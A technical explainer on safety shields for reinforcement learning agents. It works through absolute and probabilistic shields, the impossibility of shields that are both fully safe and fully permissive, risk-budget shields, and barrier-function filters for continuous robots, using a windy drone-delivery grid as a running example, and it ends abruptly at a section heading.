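Where a single failure could kill someone, a designer needs a guarantee for every run. A shield can provide it by blocking any action that could lead to an unsafe state, immediately or later. The designer computes the shield in advance from a model of the environment and a set of unsafe states. The safety proof does not depend on the policy that proposes actions, so even an untrained neural network can serve as the policy.

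### A game against the environment

To get an absolute guarantee, the designer drops the probabilities from the MDP and treats the problem as a safety game. The agent picks an action, an opponent picks any outcome the model allows, and the agent loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. An agent that never loses, whatever the opponent picks, will also stay safe in real wind, as long as the model includes everything the wind can do.

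*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* solves the game by working backwards from the unsafe states:

1. Mark every unsafe state.
2. Mark every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome that already has a mark.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing.
4. In each unmarked state, allow exactly those actions whose possible outcomes are all unmarked.

If $U$ is the set of unsafe states and $\text{Post}(s,a)$ the set of possible outcomes of action $a$ in state $s$, the marked states after each round are

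$$D_0 = U, \qquad D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{\,s : \text{Post}(s,a) \cap D_i \neq \emptyset \text{ for every action } a\,\}.$$

A simplified version of the article's drone grid has columns 1 to 5 and rows A to D, with row A furthest south. A building fills cells 5A, 5B and 5C, and a drone that reaches row D has cleared it. The drone can steer north or east, and a gust from the south-west can turn either command into a move north-east.

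Round 1 marks 4A and 4B. From 4B, steering east hits the building with or without a gust, and steering north leads to 4C or, with a gust, into the building at 5C. The same reasoning applies to 4A. Cell 4C stays unmarked because steering north from there leads to 4D or 5D.

In round 2, the algorithm marks 3A, because steering north from there may end in 4B and steering east always ends in 4A or 4B. No move from 3A hits the building directly, so a shield that checked only one move ahead would not detect the danger. The algorithm marks nothing new in round 3, so it stops.

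| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear |
| C | north, east | north, east | north, east | north | building |
| B | north, east | north, east | north | marked in round 1 | building |
| A | north, east | north | marked in round 2 | marked in round 1 | building |

In the nine safe cells south of row D, the shield blocks only steering east from 2A, 3B or 4C, which is three of the 18 possible actions. For a rule that needs memory, such as a reply deadline, the same algorithm runs on the product of the MDP and the automaton.

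### Why checking one step is enough

Every unmarked state has at least one allowed action, since step 2 would otherwise have marked it, and allowed actions lead only to unmarked states. A drone that starts in an unmarked state therefore stays in unmarked states for any number of steps. The shield needs to check only the next move because the repeated marking has already accounted for everything that could follow. This guarantee does not cover a drone that starts in 3A.

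The shield also never blocks a safe policy. A blocked action can lead to a marked state, from which the opponent can force a violation within a fixed number of moves. Each of the opponent's moves has a positive probability in the original MDP, so any policy that takes the blocked action has some chance of a violation. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version of this result in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. The designer needs to know only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. The shield for the grid is the same whether a gust strikes on half of all moves or on one in a million.

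Blocking actions that could lead to harm does not ensure that the drone delivers its parcel. The designer can keep delivery possible by also treating as unsafe any state where the battery is too low to reach the destination. A drone that keeps trying every allowed action will then arrive eventually, but nothing limits how long it takes.

### Before or after the agent's choice

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. It requires a learning algorithm that accepts such a list, as versions of PPO and deep Q-learning do. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces any action that could lead to harm, so it works with any learning algorithm. In cell 3B, a pre-shield would offer only "north", while a post-shield would let the agent choose "east" and then replace it with "north".

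A post-shield needs a rule for choosing the replacement action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest three options: a fixed action such as braking, the safest action, or the safe action with the highest estimated value. A fixed action is suitable only if it is safe in every situation where the shield may use it. Braking may not be, because a braking drone can still drift in the wind. Replacing actions can also mislead the learner. If it chooses east and the shield makes it fly north instead, it may credit the resulting reward to east. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends assigning the reward to the action that the shield executed.

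The article tests a pre-shield on a grid with two drones. The agent controls one drone, which has to deliver a package without hitting buildings or the other drone. The article computes the shield under the assumption that the second drone is actively trying to collide. It then trains PPO with and without the shield for 120,000 steps, five times each. The shielded agent had no collisions and learned the task in a fraction of the time. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward.

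### How the number of states grows

The algorithm takes time proportional to the total number of states and transitions in the model. This is a large advantage over the look-ahead shield for Atari games, whose computation grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. But the model itself can be very large, because each new variable multiplies the number of states by the number of values it can take, a problem known as state explosion. The table assumes a fast program that processes 10 million states per second and stores one bit per state.

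| Variables with ten values each | States | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 12.5 kilobytes | 0.01 seconds |
| 10 | 10 billion | 1.25 gigabytes | 17 minutes |
| 20 | $10^{20}$ | 12.5 billion gigabytes | about 317,000 years |

The best remedy is to leave out variables that have no effect on safety. A drone's shield, for example, does not need the delivery address, even though the policy does. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) did this for *Pac-Man*, a game where the player collects dots and avoids ghosts. The full model had about $10^{50}$ states because it recorded whether each dot was still there. The dots affect the score but not the danger from the ghosts, and without them the model had about $10^{12}$ states.

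That was still too many to process at once, so Jansen and colleagues calculated the risk separately for each situation and looked only ten steps ahead. This reduced the problem to many models of about a million states each. The largest maze needed about 269,000 calculations and took about six hours on one processor core. The shield limits the probability of being caught within ten steps, which is much weaker than an absolute guarantee. In mazes with three or four ghosts, the ghosts could still surround the player, because doing so took more than ten steps. In the largest maze, the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340, but the agent won almost none of its 300 training games with or without it.

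Leaving out a variable that can contribute to a violation is a mistake. A model without the battery level can't predict that a drone will crash when it runs out of power. If the designer is unsure whether a variable matters, they can let the opponent choose its value at every step. The proof then remains valid, but the shield blocks more actions.

Software has made shields easier to use but has not removed the limit. The tool TempestPy connects shields to standard training programs in a few lines of code, but it stores every state individually, so it only works for small models. Its developers, Pranger and Könighofer, plan to add symbolic methods, which describe large sets of states with compact formulas. Users must also supply the model, except in a family of grid worlds for which the software generates it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the paper that brought shields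 to reinforcement learning, called the need for a model the method's main drawback.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

So far we have assumed that the shield receives the drone's exact position. Poor sensors give it only a set of possible positions, and an action must be safe in all of them. Suppose that "west" is the only safe command in one possible position and "east" is the only safe command in another. Then no command is guaranteed to be safe, although one would be if the exact position were known. To prevent such situations, the algorithm has to solve the safety game on sets of states. A model with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets of states, or about 137 billion for $n = 37$.

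Researchers call such a model a partially observable MDP. Finding a policy for one that meets a probability target over unlimited time is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Avoiding unsafe states with certainty is easier, because it depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely they are, and the number of sets of possible states is finite. An algorithm can therefore always find the answer, but the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the model. A designer can save time with a conservative shield, which allows only some of the safe actions.

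In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the environment into parts and compute a shield for each. The agent may take an action only if every part's shield allows it. They tested this in several environments, including a maze with hidden traps (Obstacle), a rover that must not run out of energy (Refuel) and a pursuit with limited vision (Intercept).

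| Environment | States | Time for a single shield | States in a part | Total time for shields by parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | timed out | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, largest | 4,609 | timed out | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Intercept, largest | 49,235 | timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

Carr and colleagues describe the improvement as two orders of magnitude, but by their own state counts, the largest environments solved in parts were 1.6 to 5 times the size of the largest that a single shield could handle in these three families. Even the smaller figure is useful, but a 401-cell maze is still tiny.

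They prove that no sequence of allowed actions reaches an unsafe state, but not that an allowed action always exists. Suppose a designer splits the drone grid between columns 3 and 4. The calculation for the western part stops at the border and treats 4B as a safe exit because it contains no building. The western shield therefore lets the drone fly from 3A to 4B, where the eastern shield allows no action. The theorem still holds because the sequence of allowed actions ends there, but a real drone has to do something. Carr and colleagues add the cells where an agent can enter the next part to that part's starting positions, which can reveal the problem. The designer then has to mark 4B as unsafe in the western part and recompute that shield.

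### Several agents

Each additional drone on a 100-cell grid multiplies the number of states by 100, so five drones have 10 billion joint positions. One central shield that observes and controls all of them can still use the same algorithm. If each drone has to act on its own observations, most verification problems become undecidable.

Two approaches avoid this by giving up some generality. Carr and colleagues cite Melcer and colleagues' work on separate shields that need no communication between agents, and Brorholt and colleagues' work on assume-guarantee reasoning. In the second approach, each drone's shield enforces a rule, such as staying within its own range of altitudes, and assumes that the other drones follow theirs. Each calculation is much smaller, but the drones cannot make safe manoeuvres that would break a rule. The guarantee also fails if a drone without a shield enters the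 area.

### When the worst case rules out everything

Jansen and colleagues object that absolute shields often restrict the agent too much, and that a risk-free policy may not exist at all. The second problem arises in the drone grid if a rare gust can also push a drone that is steering north directly east. Round 1 then marks all of column 4 south of row D as unsafe, and the next three rounds do the same for columns 3, 2 and 1. No safe cell remains south of row D, so no shield exists for a drone that starts there.

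The safety game treats even a tiny risk of a crash the same as a certain crash. A drone that steers north from 1C now crashes only if the rare gust strikes on four moves in a row. If the gust has an independent 1% chance of striking on each move, that happens once in 100 million attempts.

The designer can respond by letting the opponent choose only conditions in which the drone is allowed to fly. If the rare gust occurs only in winds above 15 metres per second, the operator can ground the drone in such winds and restore the original shield. This works only for hazards that someone can detect in time. A motor may fail at any moment, so the designer has to accept a small probability of harm from hazards of that kind.

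Some worst-case shields still let the agent complete its task. The two-drone shield was designed for a hostile opponent, and the agent could still deliver its package. Pranger and Könighofer report a similar result on a grid where a second agent patrols a fixed route. Their shield allowed no risk and was designed as if the patroller could move adversarially, yet the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the patroller reliably. In the windy-grid experiment from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a zero-risk shield forced the drone to take a long detour around a building. The drone still delivered its package, but it earned a lower reward than it did with shields that allowed some risk.

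### The effect of blocking on learning

Blocking actions may also make learning worse. An agent that never experiences unsafe states may learn its task less well, and a policy that keeps proposing blocked actions can make the robot switch back and forth between its own plan and the shield's corrections. Oh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, these problems do not lower the performance that the agent eventually reaches.

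The theorem concerns a filter $\phi$ that replaces the proposed action $a$ with $\phi(s,a)$. It requires the following:

- The filter is perfect, meaning that it blocks every action that could leave the largest safe set and changes no other action.
- The filter, the environment's dynamics and the rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- Every training run starts in the safe set.
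- The learning algorithm finds an optimal policy in ordinary MDPs, which usually requires enough exploration.
- The operator keeps the same filter in place after training.

The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. To the agent, "east" in cell 3B is then just another command that moves the drone north. An optimal policy picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value $V$. Because the filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves safe actions alone, the agent can still choose any safe action and no others:

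$$\max_{a \in A}\Big[r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big] = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big]$$

On the left, $s'$ is the state that follows the filtered action. Since the two sides are equal in every safe state, the optimal value with the filter is the same as that of the best policy that never risks a violation. If the learned policy is within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum, so is the filtered policy that the robot executes. The agent can learn without any information about the filter, crediting rewards to the actions it proposed.

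This answers the objection about learning but not the one about worst cases. The theorem compares the learned policy only with other policies that carry no risk, so the agent still loses reward by taking the long detour on the windy grid. The theorem also covers only the policy the agent eventually learns, and Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning as an open question. With a stricter filter, the agent would be just as safe but might learn a worse policy, because it would learn the best one that filter allows.

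The experimental evidence on learning is mostly favourable. In every scenario tested in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five random seeds each, and compared filtered agents with CPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm. One filter, which relied on a network's estimate of danger, reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The other, which simulated up to 100 steps to check that a backup policy could still bring the car almost to a stop, had no violations. With either filter, the car's final reward was at least as high as with SAC and CPO. The simulation-based filter also made learning substantially faster on the task of driving fast around a circle, but made little difference on the task of reaching a goal.

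Neither filter was known to be perfect, so the theorem does not guarantee these rewards. The simulation-based filter is provably safe for this car but may block some safe actions, and the network-based filter blocks some safe actions and allows some unsafe ones. Oh and colleagues used approximations because the standard exact method cannot handle more than six continuous dimensions, and the car's observations have at least 40.

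## Shields that allow a small probability of harm

An absolute shield doesn't help when every policy carries some risk, as on the drone grid with the rare gust. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if its risk, calculated from the transition probabilities, is low enough. The designer has to know these probabilities.

Most such shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead (the horizon), because even tiny risks add up to near-certain harm over unlimited time. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life, or the time a safety procedure takes.

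### How the common shield works

Let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps of state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is unsafe. In every other state, $x_0(s) = 0$ and

$$x_h(s) = \min_a x_h(s,a), \qquad x_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s').$$

The shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ if $x_h(s,a)$ is at most the threshold $\varepsilon$. The computation takes time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

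On the drone grid, suppose that an ordinary gust turns 19% of moves into a move north-east, and that the rare gust pushes a drone steering north directly east on 1% of moves. Steering north from 4C then hits the building 1% of the time. From 4B, steering north hits it at once 20% of the time and otherwise leads to 4C, for a total risk of $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 20.8\%$. From 3C, the drone is in danger only if the rare gust strikes twice, a risk of 0.01%. These values give the risks in cell 3B:

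$$\text{north: } 0.8 \times 0.0001 + 0.19 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.208 \approx 0.4\%$$
$$\text{east: } 0.81 \times 0.208 + 0.19 \times 0.01 \approx 17\%$$

With a threshold of 5%, the shield allows north and blocks east. In 4B, no action meets the threshold, so the designer needs a fallback, such as landing or taking the safest available action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a fallback that allows every action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

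*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows the benefit of tolerating a small risk in an experiment where a drone flies through a grid whose wind direction varies by cell. It compares shields with risk thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 over a horizon of 20 steps. The zero-risk shield forced the drone into a long detour, while the other two let it fly between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than the unshielded drone. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. With either shield that tolerated some risk, the agent learned faster than with the zero-risk shield or no shield, and it earned more reward than the unshielded agent.

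An older rule, the δ-shield of Jansen and colleagues, allows an action if $\delta$ times its risk is at most the risk of the safest action in that state. With $\delta = 1$ only the safest actions remain, and with $\delta = 0$ the shield blocks nothing. The safest action always passes, so this shield needs no fallback. If the agent stops making progress, the designer can lower $\delta$ during operation without recomputing the risks.

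However, a ratio works poorly as a limit on risk. If the safest action has no risk, any positive $\delta$ blocks every risky action, however small its risk. If the safest action has a 10% risk, $\delta = 0.5$ allows an action with a 20% risk, even if the operator wanted at most 10%.

### Small risks that add up

Suppose a drone's route has three crossings. At each one it can take a shortcut with a 10% risk of crashing or a detour with no risk. The operator wants at most a 10% chance of a crash on the whole route, so they set the threshold to 10%.

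At the first crossing, the lowest achievable risk after choosing the shortcut is 10%, because the drone could take detours from then on. The shield therefore allows the shortcut. If the drone survives, the calculation at the second crossing gives 10% again, and so does the one at the third. A drone that takes every shortcut crashes with probability

$$1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%.$$

Every decision respected the threshold, but each calculation counted on careful behaviour afterwards, and the shield never enforced it.

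*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses a similar example and accepts this weakness because the alternatives have their own drawbacks. A shield that tracks past risks is hard to compute, and it blocks actions because of dangers the drone has already survived. A shield that never allows the shortcut would work on this route, but the same rule can block every action in other environments, even where safe policies exist. The article's choice makes sense for someone deciding mid-flight, when a risk already survived no longer matters, but it does not help an operator who approved the whole flight on the understanding that the risk was 10%.

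One fix is to give each step its own share of the total allowed risk, as RECREG does. An even split allows about 3.3% per crossing. This keeps the total risk within the limit but blocks all three shortcuts, even though the operator would have accepted any one of them.

A shield can also miss a risk that lies beyond its horizon. In one test by Brorholt and colleagues, the agent chose between two roads and then had to stay on the one it chose for 100 steps. The threshold was 5%. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the agent learned to take the more rewarding road and broke the safety rule in 40.1% of episodes, exactly as often as without a shield. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and never broke the rule, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In another test, where the agent had to collect rewards near a gravity well, extending the horizon from 6 to 200 steps reduced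 violations from 47.1% to 1.5% of episodes and the reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

The three-crossings example suggests that a shield needs only a better memory. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that memory is not enough. They consider two properties that a designer would want from a shield when the limit on the probability of a violation is $\nu$:

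- **Safety:** whatever policy the agent uses, the policy that results from the shield's corrections meets the limit.
- **Permissiveness:** if the agent's policy already meets the limit, the shield never changes its choices.

An absolute shield has both properties when $\nu = 0$. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct a five-state MDP in which no shield has both.

In this example, the limit is 50%. From the start state, the wind carries the drone to a left or right gap, each with probability 50%. In either gap, "wait" leads to safety and "go" always leads to a crash. The five states are the start, the two gaps, safety and the crash.

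| Choice in the left gap | Choice in the right gap | Chance of a crash | Meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | wait | 0% | yes |
| go | wait | 50% | yes |
| wait | go | 50% | yes |
| go | go | 100% | no |

Suppose some shield is both safe and permissive. If the drone arrives in the left gap and proposes "go", the agent may be using the policy "go left, wait right", which meets the limit, so the shield must let the drone go. If the drone arrives in the right gap and proposes "go", the agent may be using "wait left, go right", so the shield must let it go there too. The policy "go left, go right" therefore also passes through the shield unchanged, and the drone always crashes under that policy, so the shield is not safe, which contradicts the assumption. Replacing "go" with a random choice between the two actions does not help, since that would also change a policy that meets the limit.

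The same argument works for a limit of 10%. Suppose the wind carries the drone to each of the two gaps with probability 5%, into a building with probability 5%, and to safety otherwise. A policy that enters only one gap crashes 10% of the time, and a policy that enters both crashes 15% of the time.

A limit on the probability of harm applies to all the runs that could happen, but a shield has information about only the current one. Whether "go" is acceptable in the left gap depends on what the agent would have done in the right gap, which no record of the current flight contains and more computing power would not supply. An absolute limit avoids this problem because a single run that can end in a crash breaks it, whatever happens in the other runs.

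### Shields that give up one of the two properties

Heck and colleagues propose several shields, which differ in how they account for the runs that did not happen. The optimistic shield treats the agent as if it would have acted as safely as possible in all of them. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken:

$$\sum_{k} \Pr(\text{history up to step } k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k, d_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big)$$

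$V_{\min}$ is the lowest achievable risk from a state, and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest achievable risk after the agent's choice $d_k$, which may be random. The shield allows a choice as long as the total stays at or below $\nu - V_{\min}(s_0)$, the gap between the limit and the lowest risk achievable from the start. Otherwise, it allows only the safest actions. The shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but it can't guarantee that the agent will meet it. It ensures only that the choices made in the current run are consistent with some safe policy. The paper's theorem establishes only this weaker property, although its conclusion lists the shield among those that guarantee safety.

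The pessimistic shield assumes the agent would have done the most dangerous thing possible in every other run. It allows a risky choice only after the agent has been careful enough to offset this assumed danger. With the shield, every policy meets the limit, and the shield intervenes only if the agent's choices so far are consistent with some unsafe policy. Jansen and colleagues had considered a simpler rule, which requires an action to stay within the limit even if the agent makes the worst choices afterwards. They rejected it because it can leave the agent with no allowed action. The pessimistic shield avoids this by always allowing the safest actions.

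A saturated shield is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any more policies. In the example with the two gaps, one saturated shield allows "go" only on the left and another only on the right. Others divide the risk, for instance by allowing "go" with a probability of up to 30% on the left and 70% on the right. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one. The designer also has to decide which safe policies to give up.

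The table shows how often an agent crashes if it proposes the risky action at every opportunity. The limit is 10% for the three crossings and 50% for the two gaps.

| Shield | Three crossings | Two gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Common threshold shield | 27.1% | 0% |
| Optimistic | 10% | 100% |
| Pessimistic | 10% | 0% |
| One possible saturated shield | 10% | 50% |

At the crossings, the optimistic shield allows the first shortcut, which uses up the limit. The pessimistic shield allows only the last shortcut, after two detours. In the gaps, the optimistic shield lets the drone go on both sides, because each flight on its own looks like part of a policy that meets the limit.

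### Building a shield from experience

Although Heck and colleagues cannot compute a saturated shield directly, they can approach one step by step. Their method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of the agent's past behaviour, where each entry contains a history and the choice the agent made next. For each entry, the method calculates the highest violation probability that any policy could reach if the shield also allowed that choice. It adds the choice to the shield only if this probability stays within the limit.

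With the two gaps, a log might contain "go" on the left followed by "go" on the right. The program would add the first and reject the second. If the entries came in the opposite order, the shield would allow "go" only on the right. A useless risk early in the log can therefore keep the program from adding a valuable one later.

The method also works without a log. After each episode under the current shield, the program tries to add the agent's proposed choices to those the shield allows. The shield blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it but may allow it from the next episode on.

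Updating the shield during an episode would be faster but unsafe. If the wind carried a drone to the left gap, the shield would allow "go" there because it had not yet allowed "go" in the right gap, and vice versa. The drone would crash either way, even though each updated shield is safe on its own.

Heck and colleagues tested these shields in four environments with 15 to about 87,000 states. The table gives their results for agents trained only for reward, with a limit of 20%. Each entry gives the chance of a violation within 50 steps, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The δ-shield here uses the difference between risks. The original uses their ratio, and it blocked every risky choice because all four environments had a risk-free policy.

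| Environment | No shield | Absolute shield | δ-shield (difference) | Built between episodes | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 0%; 2% | 12.5%; 74% | 12.5%; 94% | 12.5%; 97% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; 100% | 6.2%; 87% | 9.7%; 91% |
| Drone delivery, small | 24.0% | 0%; 21% | 24.0%; 100% | 16.0%; 54% | 20.0%; 66% |
| Drone delivery, large | 91.2% | 0%; 16% | 13.9%; 92% | 19.7%; 73% | 20.0%; 74% |

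The shields built from experience stayed within the limit and allowed far more than the absolute shield in three of the four environments. The δ-shield had no effect on safety in the power-management and small drone environments, where it let the agent exceed the limit. In the large drone environment, it stayed within the limit and allowed more than the shields with a guarantee, but a designer could not have counted on this in advance. The pessimistic shield allowed almost exactly what the absolute shield did, so its guarantee brought little practical benefit. With the optimistic shield, the agent broke the rule 58.6% of the time in the large drone environment.

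The guarantee makes shields modestly slower and requires a modest amount of memory. Shields built between episodes handled 700 to 1,800 decisions per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the absolute shield, and used up to about 430 megabytes. Most of the shields built from logs came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 steps of experience.

A larger problem is that such a shield cannot apply what it learns about one history to another. With four actions and two outcomes per action, there are more than $10^{45}$ possible histories of 50 steps. The method works well for agents that follow similar routes, but when an agent in the small drone environment chose its actions at random, the log-built shield allowed no more than the absolute shield. Heck and colleagues also tried shields that consider only the current state. These allowed more in the power-management environment,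 but were as strict as the absolute shield in the large drone environment.

### Asking the agent how it will spend its risk

The theorem applies to shields that receive only the history and the agent's next choice. A designer can get around it by requiring the agent to declare how much risk it plans to take in each situation that might come next. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) introduced a shield of this kind.

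The agent starts with a risk budget $y$ equal to the limit. This is a budget for the probability of a violation, unlike the budgets for average cost in constrained MDPs. With each action $a$, the agent also assigns a new budget $v(s')$ to every possible next state $s'$. The shield accepts the combination if

$$\sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,v(s') \le y \qquad \text{and} \qquad v(s') \ge \beta(s') \text{ for every } s',$$

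where $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from $s'$. An unsafe state has $\beta = 1$, so the agent must assign it a budget of 1.

The safety proof follows from these two conditions. The first keeps the expected budget at or below its starting value. The budget is 1 after a violation and never negative, so the probability of a violation by any given step is at most the expected budget at that step. That probability therefore cannot exceed the original limit.

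In the example with the two gaps, the agent has to divide its 50% risk allowance before the wind determines which gap it reaches. It can assign 100% to the left gap and 0% to the right, which allows "go" only on the left, or the reverse. It can also assign 50% to each and go with probability one half in either gap. Always going in both gaps would require 100% in each, which the shield rejects because the average would exceed 50%. At the three crossings, the first shortcut uses the entire 10% allowance, so the drone has to take detours afterwards.

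The usual method for computing the bound $\beta$ starts from zero and repeats the recursion for the lowest risk, approaching the true value from below. Stopping it early makes states look safer than they are and invalidates the proof. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a method that also computes an upper bound. They prove that if some policy has a risk strictly below the limit, the best reward achievable with the shield approaches the best reward of any safe policy as $\beta$ becomes more accurate.

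They trained PPO with this shield in six environments, the largest with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states, and the agent met the safety limit throughout training in all of them. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither optimised the reward in every environment. The shielded agent usually learned slightly more slowly than unprotected PPO. The delay was much longer in two environments where the shielded agent had to find a way around lava, while the unprotected agent took the straight path through the dangerous area.

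In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to models with uncertain transition probabilities. They prove, under mild assumptions, that the shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe ones. This is consistent with the theorem by Heck and colleagues because the agent now supplies the information about other possible runs that an ordinary shield lacks. Designers therefore cannot simply place the shield around an existing policy, as they could with an absolute shield. The agent must learn to divide its risk budget as well as choose actions, and the number of budgets it must set at each step grows with the number of possible next states.

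## Safe regions for robots and other continuous systems

The shields described so far work through a list of states, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously, so its designer cannot list every state. The designer instead looks for a control-invariant set, a set of states from which some choice of actions keeps the robot inside the set forever. If the set contains only safe states, a filter that never lets the robot leave it provides an absolute guarantee of safety.

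A control-invariant set is usually smaller than the set of states that satisfy the requirement. Suppose an upright drone flies under a ceiling at 3 metres. Its motors can only push upwards, so the fastest way to stop a climb is to switch them off and let gravity (rounded here to 10 m/s²) do the braking. A drone climbing at speed $v$ then coasts another $v^2/20$ metres. At a height of 2.5 metres and a speed of 4 m/s, it will coast 0.8 metres and hit the ceiling whatever it does, although it has not yet broken the rule. At 3 m/s it can still stop at 2.95 metres. The largest control-invariant set therefore consists of the heights $z$ and climbing speeds $v$ with

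$$z + \frac{v^2}{20} \le 3,$$

together with every height up to 3 metres at which the drone is not climbing.

A line of algebra is enough here because the drone moves in one direction and has one control. For more complicated robots, designers solve an equation on a grid, look for a barrier function, or simulate a backup policy.

### Solving for the region on a grid

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives each state a value, which is the smallest safety margin the robot would ever have if it acted as well as possible from then on. For the drone, the margin is its distance from the ceiling. A program computes the values by solving a differential equation on a grid of states, working backwards in time until the values stop changing. The states with a value of zero or more form the largest control-invariant set, up to the numerical error of the grid.

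No other method gives such a complete answer, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The table's figures are for a grid with 100 points per dimension and four bytes per point.

| Dimensions | Example of a state | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Height and climbing speed | 10,000 | 40 kilobytes |
| 3 | A car's position across the lane, speed and heading | 1 million | 4 megabytes |
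| 4 | Position and velocity on a plane | 100 million | 400 megabytes |
| 6 | Position and velocity in space | 1 trillion | 4 terabytes |
| 10 | Position, velocity and orientation in space | $10^{20}$ | 400 billion gigabytes |

With only ten points per dimension, the ten-dimensional grid would shrink to 10 billion points. But a spacing of 30 centimetres is too coarse for a drone that can stop 5 centimetres below the ceiling.

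Obstacles make the problem worse. Bastani (2019) points out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* that to verify everything in advance for a robot meant for unfamiliar places, the designer must include the obstacles' positions in its state. Five obstacles on a plane add ten dimensions.

### Barrier functions and the nearest allowed action

A barrier function $h$ describes the region with a formula instead of a grid. It is positive inside the region, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the climbing drone, $h = 3 - z - v^2/20$. The filter then enforces the barrier inequality

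$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the action, $\dot h$ the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ a positive number that the designer chooses. In words, the robot may use up its remaining margin only at a rate proportional to that margin. Far from the edge it can do almost anything, and at the edge $h$ may not fall at all, so the robot cannot cross. The function $h$ qualifies as a barrier function only if, in every state of the region, the motors can produce some action that satisfies the inequality.

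Let $u$ be the upward acceleration that the drone's motors provide, so that its speed changes at the rate $u - 10$. Then $\dot h = -vu/10$, and the inequality becomes

$$u \le \frac{10\,\alpha\, h}{v}.$$

Switching off the motors always satisfies this, so $h$ is a valid barrier function. The table shows how the filter acts with $\alpha = 2$ per second on a drone that is climbing at 2 m/s while its policy commands 15 m/s², compared with the 10 m/s² needed to hover.

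| Height | $h$ | Highest allowed thrust | Thrust after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.8 | 18 m/s² | 15 m/s² |
| 2.0 m | 0.8 | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| 2.5 m | 0.3 | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| 2.8 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When an action has several components, the filter picks the allowed action closest to the one the policy proposed:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

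In many robots the action enters the equations of motion linearly. The inequality is then linear in $u$, and a computer can find the nearest action that satisfies it in milliseconds or less. With a single inequality and no motor limits, a one-line formula gives this action. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to filter actions in 4,096 simulations at once.

Suppose a wheeled robot controls its velocity directly, an obstacle lies half a metre to the east, and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. The robot may approach the obstacle at no more than 0.5 m/s. If its policy outputs 2 m/s east and 1 m/s north, the filter changes this to 0.5 m/s east and 1 m/s north. If the policy outputs 2 m/s due east because its goal lies behind the obstacle, the robot slows down and in effect stops in front of it, although it could have driven round. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using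 Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* lists such deadlocks among the open problems of barrier filters, along with states in which no action satisfies all the inequalities.

### Why barrier functions are hard to find and check

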